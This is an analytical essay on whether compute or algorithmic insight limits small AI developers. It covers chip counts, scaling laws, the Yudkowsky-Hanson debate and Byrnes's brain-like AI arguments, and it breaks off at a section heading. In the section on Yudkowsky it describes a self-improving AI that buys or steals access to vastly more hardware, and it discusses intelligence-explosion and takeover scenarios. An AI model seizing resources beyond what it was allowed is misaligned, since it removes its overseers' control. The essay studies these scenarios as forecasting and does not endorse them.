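# Compute or algorithmic insight: what limits a small developer of advanced AI

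## What a small developer needs, and how far it is from the largest laboratories

Compute, or computing power, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Developers train an AI model by having specialised chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data, and they need chips again to run the finished model. The frontier developers, the few laboratories that train the most capable models, each use hundreds of thousands of these chips or more. But developers also need to know which operations the chips should perform, and that knowledge can come from places with very little hardware.

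Could a person, a start-up or some other small group build advanced AI? The same question applies to self-improving AI ("seed AI" in older texts), which does the research or engineering that makes its successor more capable. A developer counts as small if it has at most a hundredth as much compute as the largest laboratories.

A small developer might be ten skilled people who own one server with eight Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and have read everything the frontier developers have published. If they still cannot build advanced AI, they may lack hardware, in which case they need more machines. They may instead lack algorithmic insight, meaning a method that gets more capability out of the same compute or produces a capability that no known method can. In that case, adding a thousand servers might only make the wrong program run faster.

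### What one server can do

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and measure training runs in total FLOP. One H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the inputs to AI. A server with eight H100s therefore has a rated speed of about 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that training achieves 30% of the rated speed. At that rate the server performs roughly 1.5×10^23 FLOP in a year, or half that when training with more precise 16-bit numbers.

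The compute needed to train a model depends on the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter to compute the model's output and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Total training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, which comes to 6×10^22 FLOP. The ten people could match that in about five months if nothing broke.

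The server's owners need memory as well as speed. A chip's memory has to hold the parameters it is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the server's eight have 640. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with open weights (anyone can download its parameters and run it), has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which is more than the server can hold. The owners can round the parameters more coarsely or buy chips with more memory, but allowing more time won't help. Training takes several times more memory than running a model, because the chips must also store the corrections to the parameters and running averages of past corrections.

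A developer also needs an interconnect, the links between chips. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, and latency is the delay before data arrives. Both matter because chips that train one model together must exchange data often. In the simplest arrangement, every chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. Each then computes a slightly different gradient, a list of proposed corrections to the parameters. The chips must average these gradients and apply the result before they start the next batch, or their copies of the model will drift apart.

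For a big model the lists are long. Epoch AI worked out what would happen if home computers with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 in this way. The run consists of about 235,000 updates. Sending 671 billion corrections out and back, at 32 bits each, takes about eight days per update, so communication alone would take some 5,000 years. The links inside a server carry hundreds of gigabytes per second, tens of thousands of times as much. Latency adds far less time in this arrangement, since a tenth of a second of delay per update adds up to less than seven hours over the whole run. It slows training more when developers split one model across machines, layer by layer, because data must then cross the links many times within each update. Engineers have found ways to greatly reduce the traffic, with some loss of quality, but the machines still need to exchange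 data, which is why chips in one building are more useful for training than the same chips in a thousand homes.

### Three uses of compute

Developers spend compute on experiments, the final training run and inference, and a group can have enough for one but too little for another.

Researchers first try a new idea on small models, compare the results with the old method, and check whether the advantage survives as the models grow. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told a podcast that a laboratory wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a big run. Each test may be small, but there are very many of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training and the other half to serving users. Within research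 and training, Epoch AI estimates that experiments took more compute than final training runs in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share of its compute to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

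The final training run, which turns the chosen method into a finished model, has two stages. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. The run needs many well-connected chips at the same time, so a developer with enough total compute may still be unable to do it if that compute is spread over ten years or ten cities. The second stage can matter a great deal. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining performance but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This is encouraging for a small developer, who can download an open-weight model and pay only for the second stage. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, starting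 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, and it is often limited by memory rather than arithmetic. A chatbot company needs inference to serve its customers, but the ten people could choose not to have customers. They would still need inference if they wanted self-improving AI, because an AI has to run to do research, and a hundred copies need far more hardware than one. Reinforcement learning uses inference too, since the model must produce attempts before they can be scored. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the parameters.

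So our group could get stuck in several ways. They could have an excellent method but be unable to tell it apart from their nine bad ones. They could know which method works but be unable to train a large model with it. Or they could obtain a large model, perhaps by downloading it, but be able to run only a copy or two, slowly.

### The size of the gap

The largest training run that outsiders have been able to estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

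On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. It had been natural to assume that every recent leading model had passed that mark, probably by a wide margin. Laboratories keep the numbers secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders had to guess, and Kaplan said that public estimates had typically been too high. The total includes reinforcement learning, and in many cases the company used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, as backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong the next day in *backslashN's Shortform*.

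This disclosure should probably shift one's estimate of the gap by a factor of several for a typical strong model, and by less for the very strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. He had guessed 3×10^26 FLOPs for the Opus 4 series, the tier below those, but halved his estimate of the hardware used, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. The figure also doesn't carry over to other companies. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure.

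The gap in hardware is much larger than the gap in training runs. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) 615,000. These estimates have wide error bars, from 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI, whose fleet had grown about seventeenfold in two years. OpenAI had about 200,000 times the hardware of a ten-person team with eight H100s, and any plausible correction to the estimates would still leave that team very far behind.

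Much of this hardware sits in a few places. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, held the equivalent of 1.11 million H100s in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects 1.82 million for early 2027. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated from satellite images that Huawei's Horinger site, one of the biggest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. They also count Nvidia's newer B200 as two and a half H100s, so upgrading would help our group a little.

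The table gives the time each of these machines would need for one run of 10^26 FLOP, at 30% of rated 8-bit speed. The estimates leave out memory and interconnect limits, which makes the small machines look better than they are.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | about 670 years |
| Server with eight B200s | 20 | about 270 years |
| One hundredth of OpenAI's end-2025 fleet | 17,400 | about 110 days |
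| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | about 24 days |
| Colossus 2, August 2026 | 1,112,000 | about 42 hours |
| OpenAI's whole end-2025 fleet | 1,743,000 | about 27 hours |

The third row marks the upper edge of what counts as a small developer. A company with 17,400 H100s is tiny compared with OpenAI, yet in under four months it could in principle complete a training run as large as those behind most of the 2026 Claude models. It would have no chips free for experiments during that time, so it would need to know the right method beforehand. By contrast, Anthropic's end-2025 fleet could perform about 2×10^28 FLOP in a year, enough for two hundred such runs.

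Most small developers are far below that upper edge. A university group with ten eight-chip servers would need 67 years. By the end of 2025, start-ups that train models over the internet, pooling machines from many owners, had managed runs of 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI described that as a thousand times less than the largest models. It is about 170 to 1,700 times less than 10^26 FLOP.

### Effective compute and the binding constraint

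These comparisons treat every FLOP as equal, and they aren't. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a method gets from each unit of compute, relative to some earlier method. Researchers combine the two in one quantity:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × physical compute

In the reply, Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods discovered since then triple algorithmic efficiency. A developer who knows the new methods could then reach the same level with 10^26 FLOP. Differences in algorithmic efficiency could also explain why some large models disappoint. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers quoted by Transformer suspect that xAI lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements.

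By the formula, the ten people need a method about 670 times as efficient as the one behind a 10^26 run to match that run within a year. If the frontier developers learn the same method, the ratio between them returns to what it was, although the small group still has its capable model. The formula assumes that known methods would get there eventually, given enough compute. If no known method can reach some capability, algorithmic efficiency for that capability is zero, and even Colossus 2 would not provide enough compute to reach it with those methods.

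A binding constraint is the input whose increase would speed a project up most, while more of the others would help little. One way to find it is to imagine multiplying each input by ten. With eighty chips, the ten people could repeat a run the size of INTELLECT-1 about every two weeks and learn something each time, although a 10^26 run would still take 67 years. A hundred researchers sharing the original eight chips would have more ideas, but each would have less than a tenth of a chip to test them on. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would help a training run as much as having eighty chips. The test therefore cannot separate insight from hardware for the final run, and what matters is which tenfold gain is easier to get.

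Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a rough model of research by Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the part used for research and development. In this model, ten times the labour speeds progress up about 3.5 times and ten times the compute about 2.8 times, so neither input is a hard limit. But the formula assumes this result, because it gives the same speed-ups from any starting point, even a million researchers sharing one chip. If the scarcer input instead sets the pace, as with drivers and lorries, then more staff would not help a team that is short of chips. Greenblatt's exponents describe a frontier developer with plenty of both, and it is doubtful that they hold for a group with a hundred thousand times less hardware.

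There are three main views on small developers' prospects of building advanced AI. Some people think the missing piece is an algorithm, and that whoever finds it could build advanced AI with hardware a small group can get. Others think compute is the constraint, because developers need large amounts of it to discover good methods as well as to use them. Still others expect small developers to reach each level of capability some time after the frontier developers, as methods spread and the compute required for that level falls.

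## The case that algorithmic insight is the constraint

Some people think that ten researchers with eight H100s already own enough hardware to build an AI more capable than any human, and that they only lack the right program. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A compact, general learning algorithm exists, because the human brain uses one.
2. Present AI methods lack it, and make up for this with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.
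3. Whoever finds it will need little compute to use it, and little further work to get from a first impressive result to an AI far beyond human ability.

A small developer needs all of this to be true. If the brain's algorithm is compact but takes a data centre to run on chips, finding it won't help a group with one server. If present methods can reach the same abilities, the frontier developers may reach them first by spending more.

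The brain is the best evidence that algorithmic insight is the constraint. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million copies of roughly the same unit, which together start out more or less random and learn everything from language to engineering. Not everyone accepts that the cortex is so uniform, but the genome puts a firmer limit on how complex the brain's design can be. It has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte, and only some of them concern the brain. Evolution also had little time to change the design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design have founded companies and flown to the moon, although life on the African savannah did little to prepare them for either.

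A general learner can have a short description, but that description might be very hard to find, since brains took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. How many operations a chip would need to do what a brain does is a separate question, and estimates differ enormously.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a small team could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most. He thought a team that had them could build an AI able to improve its own design, and that the AI's abilities might then grow from modest to overwhelming within weeks or even days, while nobody else had anything comparable.

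Hanson thought this gave far too much credit to single insights. In his view, most innovation consists of many small gains made in many places, and firms copy or buy each other's improvements before anyone gets far ahead. He also thought that a mind depends less on its architecture than on its content, the huge store of facts and skills it has accumulated. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than two decades typing in common-sense facts by hand. If he was right, a small team with a brilliant architecture could still lack nearly all the content a mind needs.

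Yudkowsky replied that a good enough learner can collect its own knowledge, and he cited human evolution as evidence. In his account, chimpanzee and human brains are broadly similar, and fairly small changes in design took our lineage from using sticks as tools to building nuclear reactors.

Developments since then fit neither Yudkowsky's view nor Hanson's well. Language models learned facts from text with a fairly simple algorithm, so nobody had to type them in. But the models needed trillions of words of human content, and large companies improved them through a long series of gains in method and scale. Hanson's view describes this history better, though Yudkowsky can still answer that language models use the wrong algorithm.

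Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to reduce the disagreement to a question about one number, k, which he borrowed from nuclear engineering. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. For an AI, k stands for the return on reinvested ability, meaning how much new ability the AI gains when it uses what it has to make itself more capable.

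Suppose the return grows only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests a million units of work then gets back the natural logarithm of 1,000,000, or about 13.8 units. If it adds those to its investment and tries again, it gets the logarithm of 1,000,013.8, which is almost the same. In this case k is below one, and self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double.

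For an intelligence explosion to happen in one place, k has to be well above one and the returns have to arrive quickly. In Fermi's reactor, 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. New chip factories are like the late neutrons, because an AI that needs more chips to improve has to wait years for each round, while one that can improve by rewriting its own software does not. Whether hardware or insight is the constraint therefore affects how fast an explosion goes as well as who can start one. Even so, the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario only starts in a basement, and it soon buys or steals access to vastly more hardware.

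An AI could start such a process even if it were good at improving AI and poor at everything else, provided that each round of improvements made the next one at least as large. The mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, but the argument doesn't require that much. The lower threshold helps a small developer, who might manage to build a narrow machine long before a complete artificial mind.

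Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be large also comes from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to achieve. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It's also doubtful how much one can infer from returns to natural selection about returns to an AI that edits its own code.

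He also took up Hanson's point about copying. Even if knowledge compounds, the leading country doesn't pull further and further ahead, because poorer countries can easily import what it knows. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because chimpanzees couldn't acquire their genes. Whether an intelligence explosion stays local therefore depends on how easily AI projects can use one another's improvements. The ten people need to keep their algorithm secret as well as discover it, because if OpenAI learned it, OpenAI could run it on 200,000 times as much hardware.

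### Byrnes's numbers

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, agrees with Yudkowsky that a small group in a basement could build advanced AI, but his argument doesn't depend on the AI improving itself. He agrees that an AI could speed up its own development. But he thinks that an AI good enough at AI research to do so would already be good at everything else, so the critical step would already have happened.

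He guesses that training and running an AI with human-level ability and speed would each take about as much hardware as one consumer gaming chip. Training on a single chip might take many months, but he expects that researchers would use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, when OpenAI trained most of GPT-4 with about 2×10^25 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2×10^22 FLOP, which our group's server could perform in about seven weeks.

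Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the first result that looks at all like general intelligence from superintelligence. Ten people could do that in three years at most. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years. He expects the crossing to take zero to two years of calendar time, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could do it. Once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

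However, Byrnes's 30 person-years cover only the last stretch of a much longer effort. He thinks that most of the work comes before the first impressive result, and that researchers have already put decades and billions of dollars into understanding the brain without reaching that result. Our group would have to be lucky or exceptionally good to join at the right point. In 2025, Byrnes estimated that the new method was "probably 5 to 25 years" away.

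Byrnes argues that the last stretch would be short because an AI that learns as the brain does has to work things out for itself. In Byrnes's view, language models instead get most of their power from imitating human text, which makes them useful early but leaves it unclear how to take them far beyond what humans know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, while a language model trained on no language would never produce any. Byrnes compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but getting it from there to far above any human takes little extra research. Developers could also give the AI more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

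All of this depends on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent, whatever training developers add. He doesn't argue for this belief, but he hopes readers who reject it will still find some of the details useful. His test in 2025 was whether AIs could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that AI research is so heavily funded that if a far better algorithm existed, someone should have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they first became possible, but he offers exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These examples are weak because thousands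 of well-paid experts weren't looking for inventions like the wheeled suitcase. Causal inference is a better example, since statisticians were confused about it for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. Nobody had proved it, even though a million-dollar prize had long been on offer. Byrnes wrote that companies might have found a proof if they had spent billions on it, but this wasn't certain. The long failure also didn't mean that the proof had to be intricate, since many proofs are hard to find but elegant in hindsight.

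On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran the whole proof through Lean and a second, independently written checker, and neither found an error.

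In one respect this supports Byrnes's analogy. Able people had failed for 167 years, but the answer came much sooner than almost anyone predicted. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further problem on the million-dollar list would be solved by the end of the year. The long record of failure was poor evidence that the solution was far away, and the same could be true of a better learning algorithm.

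It's less clear that the proof is elegant in hindsight. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, Alpöge described combining "two quite different ideas" that he had seen together in a simplified setting. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so most of the original was unnecessary. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. If the core of intelligence is like this, a researcher might write the central idea on a page and still need decades of other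 people's work to make it run, which would be closer to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's.

The way Alpöge found the proof is a bigger problem for the analogy, at least as an argument for small developers. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain helpful tools, like search engines or programming libraries. Alpöge chose the direction and spent months guiding the work, but wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me". A model trained to imitate human text, and then trained further with reinforcement learning, had helped to prove something that no human knew how to prove. This weakens the claim that present methods stop near the edge of human knowledge, although Alpöge's role makes it hard to say by how much.

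Meanwhile, Alessandro Masullo had been working alone and without AI on a separate proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that, by Masullo's own account, his 940-page manuscript is far from ready and has a number of problems. Alpöge, who works for a frontier developer, had succeeded, but he hasn't disclosed how much compute he used. An anonymous blogger at Grey Enlightenment (2026) infers from Alpöge's employer that it was more than an individual could afford, which is plausible but a guess.

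If a better learning algorithm is there to be found, as the Riemann proof was, the group most likely to find it now seems to be one with access to the strongest models, which belong to the frontier developers. A computer can check a proof line by line, but the only sure way to check a learning algorithm is to train something with it, which takes compute. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams thinks they might not carry over beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

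Byrnes had already written that he might not even care if language models discover the new method, since he worries about what happens after the discovery. That is reasonable for someone who studies the method's dangers, but it matters a great deal to a small developer, because a frontier developer that makes the discovery also has the hardware to exploit it. Two weeks after the proof, Byrnes repeated his view in *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

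### Where a new method would first work

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that even if the algorithm exists and someone is getting close to it, it would still first appear in a large data centre. Researchers will have a worse version before they have the finished one, and a developer can make up for a worse version with more compute. The commenter therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

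The commenter imagines an early version that needs a thousand times as much compute as the brain uses in a lifetime. If the finished algorithm needs 2×10^22 FLOP, this version needs 2×10^25, as much as training GPT-4. Our group's server would take about 130 years to do that much computation. A company with 17,400 H100s, the largest that still counts as a small developer, would take about three weeks. An inefficient early stage would therefore stop our group in its basement, but not every small developer.

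Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if something kept the new method from becoming superhuman for hundreds of person-years of work after it could already do impressive things, and he can't think what that would be. He adds that once researchers understand the brain's algorithm in outline, they can look up the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers whenever they get stuck.

The commenter's candidate is efficiency itself. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers took many years to get from the basic idea to the present models. The brain looks more complicated than such a model. Researchers could also combine an early version of the new method with imitation of human text, which would make the method useful sooner and the transition smoother.

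Progress in games was also slower than Byrnes suggests. Chess and Go programs took years to improve from the level of good amateurs to that of champions. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, the commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to one far above any human takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Multiplying Byrnes's figure for human level by that range gives 6×10^23 to 6×10^24 FLOP, which would take the server between four and forty years. A developer can rent more chips, and Go may be a poor guide to other tasks. But even if Byrnes is right about human level, "a little more training time" could require more compute than the ten people can afford.

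The commenter's argument seems stronger, since new AI methods have usually worked badly and inefficiently at first. But a large cluster is an advantage only if its owner tries the early version. Byrnes expects the new method to look like an unimportant niche until very late, so frontier developers busy with language models might overlook it. A small group could then be the first to make it work, provided it has enough hardware to run the inefficient early version.

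### Late software and spare hardware

In 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg worked out how quickly events would unfold if the key algorithmic discovery came late. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010) summarises their argument, which starts from a popular forecast of the time that chips as powerful as the brain would become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI would follow within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion would come soon after. Critics mostly attacked the middle step, because people with fast hardware still need to know what to run on it. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists had grown twentyfold, without a comparable jump in machine intelligence.

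Software might therefore be the bottleneck, and money can't always speed up its development. Insights are rare, and researchers have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. Sandberg wrote that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten years.

If the software for human-level AI is ready early, developers build the first such AI as soon as they can just about afford the hardware. They have no money left for a second copy, and the number of copies grows only as fast as the supply of chips. If the software arrives late, chips will have improved in the meantime, and there will be far more hardware than the AI needs, which is called a hardware overhang. Developers can then run a great many copies at once, or much faster ones, and set them to work on AI research. So the later someone expects the software to arrive, the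 more abrupt a change they should expect. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a change that is both late and smooth.

OpenAI's entire end-2025 chip fleet could run 1.74 million human-level AIs if each needed a single H100, but only one if it needed the whole fleet. Byrnes thinks the world may already have enough chips for hundreds of millions.

The ten people don't own the hardware that makes up the overhang, though. They could run only eight copies on their own machines. To turn a discovery into an abrupt change, they would need access to other people's hardware before its owners learned the algorithm. A hardware overhang makes a small group's discovery more dangerous and more valuable, and it gives the frontier developers an even bigger advantage if the secret gets out.

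The argument also assumes that the software arrives more or less complete. If the commenter on Byrnes's essay is right, early, inefficient versions would use the spare hardware, leaving less of an overhang when the efficient version arrived. Language models have been limited by hardware, since developers have used each new generation of chips about as fast as they could get it. But if another algorithm remains to be discovered, the hardware being built for language models is also increasing the overhang for that algorithm.

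### Start-ups that bet on new ideas

Investors have bet billions of dollars on the view that ideas are scarcer than computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. That September it had ten employees, as many as our group, and its executives told Reuters that it had raised $1 billion for computing power and hiring, but did not say how they would divide the money. By April 2025 investors had added about $2 billion and valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist and a critic of language models, has made a similar bet. His start-up AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop AI that learns how the physical world behaves.

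Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an age of research, in which scaling up the known recipe would no longer be enough. He also said that his company, Safe Superintelligence, was less short of compute than it seemed, because its larger rivals use so much of theirs to serve customers. This does narrow the gap, but the half of OpenAI's fleet that goes to research and training still comes to about 870,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly $40,000 per installed H100, Safe Superintelligence could have bought 75,000 with all the money it had raised.

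On the same assumption, the best-known company to bet on ideas over scale has raised $3 billion, and spending just a quarter of that on chips would make it too big to count as a small developer. Sutskever told Patel that the company had enough compute to prove its approach right, but that may be much less than it would need to build a superintelligence.

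## The case that compute is the constraint

People who think compute is the constraint would disagree with Sutskever's investors. Language models have improved with compute so regularly that developers can forecast part of the result of a training run before they pay for it. Methods that relied on clever design in place of compute have mostly done worse than simpler ones that used more of it. And many of the best new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. If this is right, our ten people could read every secret document at OpenAI and gain little, because what they learned would only be useful on hardware they don't have.

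### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit compute had far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the task. In chess, for example, researchers spent decades trying to program computers with what masters know, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

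He explained this by pointing out that compute keeps getting cheaper. A researcher who assumes computing power is fixed can make quick progress by building in expert knowledge, but that progress levels off, while search and learning keep improving as computers improve.

Sutton's lesson is good advice about which kind of algorithm to look for, but developers still have to find it. Deep Blue's style of search didn't work for Go, and DeepMind needed neural networks that could judge a position. Byrnes could accept the lesson too, since he expects a general learner, which is the sort of method Sutton recommends. Sutton himself told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models rely heavily on human knowledge, and that systems learning from their own experience would probably overtake them. His examples also compare different decades, as compute became cheaper for everyone, rather than rich and poor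 developers in the same year.

### What a scaling law predicts

More direct evidence came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, in work done with OpenAI. A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In its simplest form the law is

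L(C) = E + k × C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the rest shrinks, and k depends on the method and the units.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models for which E was 1.9 and α was 0.093. The models reached a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 FLOP, so the formula becomes roughly

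L(C) = 1.9 + 3.4 × (C / 10^15)^(−0.093)

A year of training on our group's server (1.5×10^23 FLOP) gives a loss of 2.49, and a run of 10^26 FLOP gives 2.22. The first model would typically assign the correct next token a probability of about 8%, and the second about 11%. These numbers are only an illustration, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than current models have.

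Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute. The ten people therefore can't close the gap by being patient. But the frontier developer also gets strongly diminishing returns, since 670 times the compute removes less than half of the avoidable loss left in the small group's model.

Scaling laws are attractive because developers can fit them to small runs and then extrapolate to larger ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Few other research investments are so predictable, which helps to explain why companies were willing to spend billions on hardware.

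However, loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, because the simple formula leaves out reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models improved with almost no change in pretraining. A model with a lower loss can even be less capable. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index.

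Total training compute is not a reliable guide either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that GPT-5 was the strongest model available at its release, although OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found that it gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments.

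Over longer periods the connection looks closer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that both this length and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. They assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so a hardware slowdown would slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress. But any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will correlate closely, so measuring compute's contribution requires separating it from everything else that improved.

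### Dividing the credit

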